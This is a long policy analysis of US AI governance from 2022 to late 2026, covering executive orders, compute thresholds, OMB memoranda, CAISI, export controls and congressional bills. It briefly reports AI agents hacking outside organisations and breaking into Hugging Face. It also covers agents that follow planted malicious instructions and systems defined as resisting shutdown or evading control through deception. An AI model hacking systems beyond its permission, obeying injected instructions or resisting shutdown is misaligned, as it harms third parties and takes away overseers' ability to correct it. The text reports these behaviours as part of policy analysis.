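The civil-rights material came first. EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), a statement from an American privacy group, recalls that Biden's science advisers announced the project in October 2021. They wanted to set out the rights that data-driven technologies should respect. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) appeared a year later, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It has five principles:

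- Automated systems should be safe and effective, with testing before use and monitoring afterwards.
- Designers should protect people from algorithmic discrimination.
- People should have a say over how others use data about them.
- People should know when a system is in use and why it reached its result.
- People should be able to opt out in favour of a human where appropriate, and reach a human when the system fails.

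The Dutch benefits department had violated most of these principles with its risk model. The principle on discrimination also says designers should guard against data that stands in for race or another demographic trait, a problem Amsterdam tried to avoid by leaving out postal codes. According to the National Law Review's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Blueprint*, the safety principle encourages developers to consult diverse communities, a modest version of what DAIR wants.

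The Blueprint's legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint therefore failed the second test for institutionalisation, but it gave future drafters a text to work from. A year later, Biden told his budget office to turn parts of it into requirements for federal agencies.

### The duty to report large training runs

By then the administration had also taken up catastrophic risk. Fifteen AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and the executive order made some of the information sharing they had promised a legal requirement.

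The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies this duty to "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. The order does not mention extinction, but it made loss of control part of an American legal definition in October 2023, almost two years before experts wrote it into the EU's Code of Practice.

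A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to give the government three kinds of information:

1. its training plans and how it protected the training from attack
2. who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, and how the company protected them
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the problems

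The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will meet a definition based on abilities, so the order set a temporary rule that the commerce secretary could replace. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower because such models are usually much smaller than chatbots but are more directly relevant to designing pathogens.

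Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and simple division shows how this relates to the thresholds for models:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

10^23 ÷ 10^20 = 10^3 seconds, or about 17 minutes

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take several weeks, but the cluster rule still identified the places where a company could train a reportable model fairly quickly. No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have passed 10^26, so the threshold targeted the next generation of models.

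A company that found its model could help someone build a weapon only had to report the result. The order gave the government no power to stop the model's release.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order presents the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". It also used emergency economic powers to start work on rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. This concern about foreign rivals is close to the race framing, as are the order's passages on American leadership in AI.

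### Discrimination, workers and consumers

Biden's order gives far more space to ordinary uses of AI than its reputation suggests. It required the labor secretary to publish principles for employers and to make clear that companies monitoring staff with AI must still pay them for all hours worked. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights law and report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. Two departments had to advise states on using algorithms in public benefits, including how to detect unjust denials and let people appeal to a human. The housing secretary had to explain how tenant screening can violate fair-housing law.

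On catastrophic risk, the order says the commerce secretary "shall require" companies to report. On discrimination and working conditions, it mostly required department heads to publish guidance, and it only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider using their powers. It also encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules on competition in AI, which relates to critical scholars' concern about unequal power.

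The order required companies planning very large models to report to the government, but it placed no new reporting requirement on companies whose software rejected tenants. This was partly because presidents have limited control over independent regulators and can't create a new anti-discrimination law for private employers by decree. Civil-rights law already bound those employers, whereas no law made developers disclose their safety tests.

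### The US AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while in Britain for the summit. Biden's order does not mention such an institute. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST, an agency that existed independently of the order. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would support the duties the order had given the department.

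The US AI Safety Institute's original tasks were broad. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists testing advanced models, reducing algorithmic discrimination, and authenticating AI-generated content. The British institute's original remit also included bias.

Catastrophic risk became more prominent once the institute got access to models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release, test them, and work with the companies to reduce the risks it found. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) connected the agreements with a growing push to regulate potentially catastrophic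 risks, including a controversial bill in California. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, looking mainly at biology, hacking and software development.

The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The government could demand the results of a company's tests, at least for a model above the threshold, but could run its own tests only if the company voluntarily cooperated.

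### Minimum practices for federal agencies

The civil-rights provisions led to something closer to a set of rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published a draft memorandum two days after Biden signed the order. It received about 200 written comments, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

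In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB's director, Shalanda Young, defined AI as "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. She also listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. A parallel category covered AI that could affect people's safety.

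Before using a rights-impacting system, an agency had to document its purpose, expected benefit, risks and data, and test it under realistic conditions. Someone who had not helped build the system then had to review it. The agency had to check whether seemingly neutral data could stand in for race or age and whether performance differed significantly between demographic groups, reduce harmful differences, and consult affected communities. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, and offer human review where practicable.

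Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. This made M-24-10 much stronger than the Dutch register, which records systems without setting conditions for their use. But each agency's chief AI officer, a post the order created, could waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations, though the agency had to publish a summary of the reasons. Intelligence agencies and national security systems were exempt.

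The memorandum didn't require agencies to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud, so people in the position of the Dutch parents could not have avoided the risk model, although they should have received notice of a decision against them. Young's definition of AI also excluded software that only follows rules written by people, so the memorandum would not have covered Australia's Robodebt, which relied on simple income averaging.

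### Three objections

The first dispute was over whether computation is a reasonable measure of danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the governance of computing power, defended thresholds in another 2024 paper as an initial filter that regulators can use to decide which models to examine more closely.

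When a model above the threshold only has to be reported, wrongly including a harmless one only means some paperwork for its developer. Leaving out a dangerous model is more serious, and the order had no good way to cover a small model with dangerous abilities unless Commerce changed the technical conditions. The order did set a separate threshold for biology, which shows that its drafters did not think one number suited every kind of model.

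Republicans in Congress objected to the order's legal basis, and a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024. Critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that using it to oversee the testing of commercial software went beyond the law's purpose. The administration's defenders could reply that the Act also lets the government collect information about industries important to defence, and that Biden was only asking for information. No court had settled the question when the order ended.

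This legal basis looked odd partly because the administration relied on a law made for national defence but wrote the order mainly in the language of ordinary regulation. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and the media. They distinguish language about threats, which names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from language about risks, which supports precaution within ordinary regulation. Biden's order was mainly about risks. Its most frequent codes were "risk", at about 42%, and "regulation", at about 20%. Code counts don't measure which provisions had consequences, though, and the strictest duty on companies was the one that relied on defence powers.

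Civil-rights advocates objected instead, as did critics of the Bletchley summit, that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Harris tried to answer this objection in a speech in London on the day she announced the institute. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) adds that she had met civil-rights, labour and consumer leaders that July, and had called the choice between innovation and consumers' rights a false one.

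Redefining "existential" in this way let the administration talk about both agendas at once, but it did not settle how much money or enforcement each would get. The complaint is fair for private companies, where only the reporting duty was new. It is less convincing for the government's own systems, because M-24-10 required agencies to stop using systems that did not comply, whereas the order never required a developer to abandon a dangerous model.

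### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. That order cancelled 78 of Biden's actions together, so it gives little indication of which parts of the AI order Trump's administration disliked, and the changes that followed are better evidence.

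The duty to report large training runs ended at once. Commerce had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it. The instructions to other departments also lost their force, although guidance those departments had already published did not automatically lapse. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order.

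M-24-10 stayed in effect until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In the new memorandum, Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster, but he kept much of the earlier structure. He merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", with a similar definition. Agencies still had to follow minimum practices or stop using any system that did not comply, but they had another year to document the practices.

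| Principle in the Blueprint | Practice in M-24-10 (2024) | Practice in M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review, monitoring | Kept, though limited pilots are exempt |
| Protection from discrimination | Measure differences between groups and reduce harmful ones | Assess effects on civil rights and plan for problems such as unlawful discrimination |
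| Data privacy | Mostly left to existing privacy policy | Include privacy in the impact assessment |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No separate practice |
| Human alternatives | Human review, appeals and an opt-out | Human review and appeals kept, with an opt-out only from pilots, where possible |

The most important loss is the specific duty of agencies to measure whether their systems work worse for one demographic group than another. Amsterdam discovered the bias in Smart Check through this kind of measurement. Discrimination laws still apply, but an agency that does not take the measurement is less likely to find unlawful discrimination. A general option for users and the public to give feedback also replaced the duty to consult underserved communities.

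Other parts of the order continued in a new form or under a new name. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and published lists of AI uses. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. American states later reused the 10^26 threshold in their laws.

### Why some parts were easy to remove

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without giving reasons or consulting anyone. Repealing a final regulation usually takes a public notice, a comment period and an explanation that can survive a court challenge, and repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, and the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, so the reporting duty depended almost entirely on who won that year's election.

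Civil-rights practices inside the government had more legal protection than the reporting requirement for companies. Vought notes that the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump had signed, required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and he presents the safeguards for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties as consistent with that Act. The Advancing American AI Act supports the lists of AI uses. Trump's second administration rewrote the practices, but it could not leave agencies without any guidance. No statute required companies to report training runs, so when the order was revoked, the government did not have to replace that requirement.

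## The United States since 2025, from removing barriers to reviewing frontier models

Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the national governments in these cases, his has come closest to adopting the accelerationist narrative. Yet in June 2026 his administration asked developers to let it examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers.

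### The manifesto and the Action Plan

In Executive Order 14179, Trump credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and described some existing policies as barriers to innovation. This is close to Andreessen's view, but their goals differ. Trump's stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Andreessen wants growth, from which he expects everyone to gain, whereas only one country can be dominant.

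The order applied only to officials, who had 180 days to write a new plan. The White House published the resulting *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that July under the title *Winning the Race*. It makes recommendations to federal agencies and places no duties on companies.

Several recommendations follow Andreessen closely. The White House wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission to reconsider investigations that might burden developers. It encouraged companies to release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also wanted NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guidance on AI risks. Andreessen's manifesto likewise lists "sustainability" and "social responsibility" as enemy slogans.

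But the White House took danger more seriously than Andreessen does. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and recommended research on how models work internally and how to control them. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. These measures are modest, but an advocate of the existential-risk narrative would support all of them.

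### Export controls, industrial policy and "woke" models

Andreessen expects free markets to make a country strong, whereas Trump has also relied on the state. The White House's Action Plan recommended stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, including checks on where the chips end up. Someone who believes the United States is in a race with China would want to keep the chips from China, but an accelerationist has little reason to support the controls, since a chip does useful work in any country.

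The administration has not applied chip export controls consistently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. On 16 November Commerce tightened the controls with an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

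The second departure from Andreessen is industrial policy. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump announced a "coordinated national effort" to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Companies propose the packages, and the government chooses which ones to support with financing and diplomacy. He wanted other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. His November order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), said America was "in a race for global technology dominance" and directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform for AI research. A planned national research programme is hard to reconcile with Hayek's argument, which Andreessen relies on, that no central planner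 knows enough to run an economy.

Another of Trump's July 2025 orders, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and remain ideologically neutral. Trump gave diversity, equity and inclusion as his main example of an ideology that distorts a model's answers. Agencies' contracts apply these requirements to the companies that sell to them, and a company may have to pay for shutting down a model that breaks the terms. The order does not restrict which models companies sell to private customers.

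The neutrality rule uses the language of bias for almost the opposite purpose from Biden's M-24-10, which dealt with unequal results for different groups. Trump's order concerns the political content of a model's answers, so a model could satisfy it and still rank job applicants unfairly.

### The institute under a new name

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in foreign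 models.

Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name and dropped algorithmic discrimination from its work, as the British government had done with its own institute four months earlier. The British government listed loss of control among its institute's priorities, but Lutnick did not.

CAISI's work on foreign models serves the AI race as well as safety. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This result helps people choosing a model compare security risks, and it also gives them a reason to buy an American one.

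CAISI still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's testing of frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The article also cites a report that three senior CAISI officials were moving to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

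By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Head Topics' summary, *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, adds that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the successor resigned after a few months. It also reports critics' worries that the White House could soften or suppress findings to favour the industry. The halt in publishing doesn't prove this, since a small centre without a permanent director might publish little anyway, but nobody outside the government can currently check what the tests find.

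### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration took five formal steps in 2026, and they differ greatly in legal force.

| Date | Step | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 on frontier models and cyber security | Federal agencies; developers may take part |
| 12 to 30 June | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nobody by law |
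| 29 September | Order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | Executive-branch staff |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Its members, who owe a report within 120 days |

The first step nearly failed when Trump, who was due to sign a broader version of Order 14409 on 21 May, put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". His change of mind reportedly followed calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump said that day that the United States was ahead and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

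The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for what it calls "covered frontier models":

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyber attacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides what result makes a model "covered".
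2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The text places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Because the partners also get the model early, the government could see it well before the public does. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The intended users of the defensive tools include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

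Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a developer can ignore the framework without breaking the law.

*Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) overstates how similar Trump's order is to Biden's when it says that policy has come full circle since Biden's order was revoked. Biden's order made reporting compulsory, used a public compute threshold, and covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyber attacks. Trump's uses a secret threshold that measures capability directly and concerns only cyber attacks. Measuring capability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, but because the threshold is secret, companies can't tell whether they have crossed it and outsiders can't argue that it is in the wrong place.

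Lawyers for the industry still saw the order as a policy shift. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned clients that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

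Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use compulsion. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them, whether abroad or in the United States. The controls took effect immediately. Anthropic said it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

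The Internet Governance Project argues that Commerce did exactly what Trump had promised not to do. That is not quite right legally, because section 3(c) only prevents that section from being read as authorising licensing and does not limit the government's other powers. Export law has long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so Commerce did not need the June order to bar foreign users. The objection is a good one in practice, though, because a government decision cut off Anthropic's American customers from a commercial product for 18 days, and developers had thought the order protected them from that.

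The episode also affected how people saw the voluntary framework. Critics summarised by the Internet Governance Project called it voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a company that refused, and business customers might avoid any model that had not been reviewed. They pointed to the company's earlier conflict with the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. They also objected that the government had published no written criteria for the review and offered no appeal. Accelerationists and civil libertarians could both make this complaint without taking a view on whether AI is dangerous.

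### From "hoax" to the White House Accord

By September OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had attacked outside organisations, and the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Trump, when asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, said he had none and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*, he called the fears an "AI Hoax" by Democrats and compared them to a global warming "scam". Vance called the executives' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse".

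A social media post can influence what officials do even though it isn't binding. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cyber security agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Former officials said that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross the president.

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a one-page safety agreement with the leaders of six companies. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

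- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. The signatories wrote that turning the Accord's steps into law might make sense over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the meetings carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to slow development.

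The first layer's wording is more interesting than its legal force. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Alignment is the existential-risk camp's term, and unintended access to other systems was the problem in that summer's incidents. So in the same month that he called AI fears a hoax, Trump signed a document that treats some of them as real, though its commitments apply only to the companies.

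### "Super intelligence" and the new Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal staff to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutes and earlier documents. He told reporters he did so because "the other word is a fake word." TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that officials had 60 days to propose their own federal definition.

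Little has changed except the names. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with a new logo and web address but the same programmes. The renaming may confuse public debate, because "super intelligence" in federal documents now covers spam filters as well as the hypothetical systems that MIRI wants to ban.

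The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and religious organisations. It will examine cyber security, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, and deliver its report on risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

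The group can only recommend rules, although some of its members run agencies that can impose them. Trump described its purpose as ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He chose an intelligence chief to lead it, which suggests that he sees AI risk mainly as a matter of national security.

### The administration's case

In the purpose section of Order 14409, Trump wrote that the United States leads the world because of its talented industry "and because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents the repeal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies as the start of a new era of innovation. Under this argument, China will take the lead if America slows down, and a world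 led by Chinese AI would be more dangerous than one with imperfect American safeguards.

On this view, security measures are compatible with deregulation. Trump accepts in the order that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations", and Cairncross described the task as balancing speed with keeping the technology away from "people who would do us harm, our adversaries". On the same view, the government should work with the companies because they understand their own systems best and have every reason to avoid a disaster. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance made this preference for cooperation over regulation his theme on the day of the Accord. Vance had taken a similar message to the Paris summit in 2025.

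The administration supports some AI laws. In its legislative framework of March 2026, it asked Congress for laws to protect children, keep electricity prices from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Some of these goals concern present harms, but none concerns models that escape control.

Even some of Trump's critics see merit in the argument about China. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Anita Chabria, who calls his position indifference, concedes that he has a fair point about the danger of an authoritarian government's values shaping the most powerful systems. She asks whether a country can pursue both leadership and safety. The administration's answer works only if the danger comes from whoever holds the technology. MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous in anyone's hands, in which case winning the race would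 give no protection.

### Critics in both parties

Some critics question whether the companies should be trusted. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behaviour is harder to explain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Purser's institute wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers. Stuart Russell compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Others criticise gaps in the review. Sanger and Volz point out that it does not cover open-source models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers.

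Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Trump's own side. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, mocked the argument that "if you're not accelerationist, you are supporting China" and said the country needed time to make the right decision. At a Senate hearing, Ted Cruz answered the industry's warnings with "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't" and opposed the companies' request for relief from antitrust law. The companies said they needed that relief to coordinate a slowdown.

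Republican senators have acted on this unease by proposing bills. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy proposed a compulsory "kill switch". The Republican leadership did not share their urgency, and House Speaker Mike Johnson made clear that he did not want Congress to take up the issue. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's main proposals.

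These Republicans approach AI risk differently. Bannon distrusts the technology executives as much as the technology, so his position is close to the critical narrative on concentrated power but not on discrimination. Hawley has also proposed, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, letting victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents that hack them, which would help people after the harm rather than prevent a catastrophe.

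### The bill to ban superintelligence

The most direct federal expression of the existential-risk narrative is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks.

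The ban defines the systems it covers by their abilities, which include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Its reach depends on whether a system must have all the listed abilities or only some. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so if one ability were enough, the ban could cover models that companies were already using. If a system had to have every ability, the ban might take effect only once a model was able to resist it.

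The bill is close to MIRI's programme but lacks its international half. An American ban would stop the companies that currently lead, but developers elsewhere could continue. Supporters can reply that the United States can hardly ask China for a ban it hasn't accepted itself. Opponents will say that acting alone would lose America the race. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI, but it includes no commitment to stop anything.

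Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the bill, was also preparing a narrower proposal. It would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of federal safeguards was in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The ban targets a process inside the laboratory, where the British institute had warned that risks now emerge.

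### The 2026 elections and Congress since then

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributed the result to frustration over high prices, the war with Iran and corruption. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but a voter can name several major factors, so this doesn't show that AI decided the election. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants a slower pace of development, ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so much of the anger may have been about electricity bills and land rather than superintelligence.

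The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. A minority of senators can block a vote on a bill by filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end it, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate but doubts it could survive a veto unless there is another shocking incident.

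The outgoing Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after incidents. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

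The main frontier bill is changing as power shifts. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that Biden never had. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and without him she could lose the Republican votes she needs.

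Congress has been closest to agreement on restricting chip exports. In October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The scandal helped a bipartisan effort to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The race framing can thus unite members of Congress against the president's policy, but they still disagree about what a safety law should contain.

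### Retreat or a different way to race

Fear of the technology itself does not seem to have driven the policy shift of 2026. If it had, the government would presumably have used its strongest powers on models that evade control. Instead, it used compulsion in June to keep foreigners away from two models. After the agents' attacks became known in July, it only asked companies to sign a page of promises. Under Order 14409, the NSA, an intelligence agency, sets the threshold for review. The threshold measures only the ability to attack computer systems, so a model that deceived its developers but was bad at hacking would not meet it.

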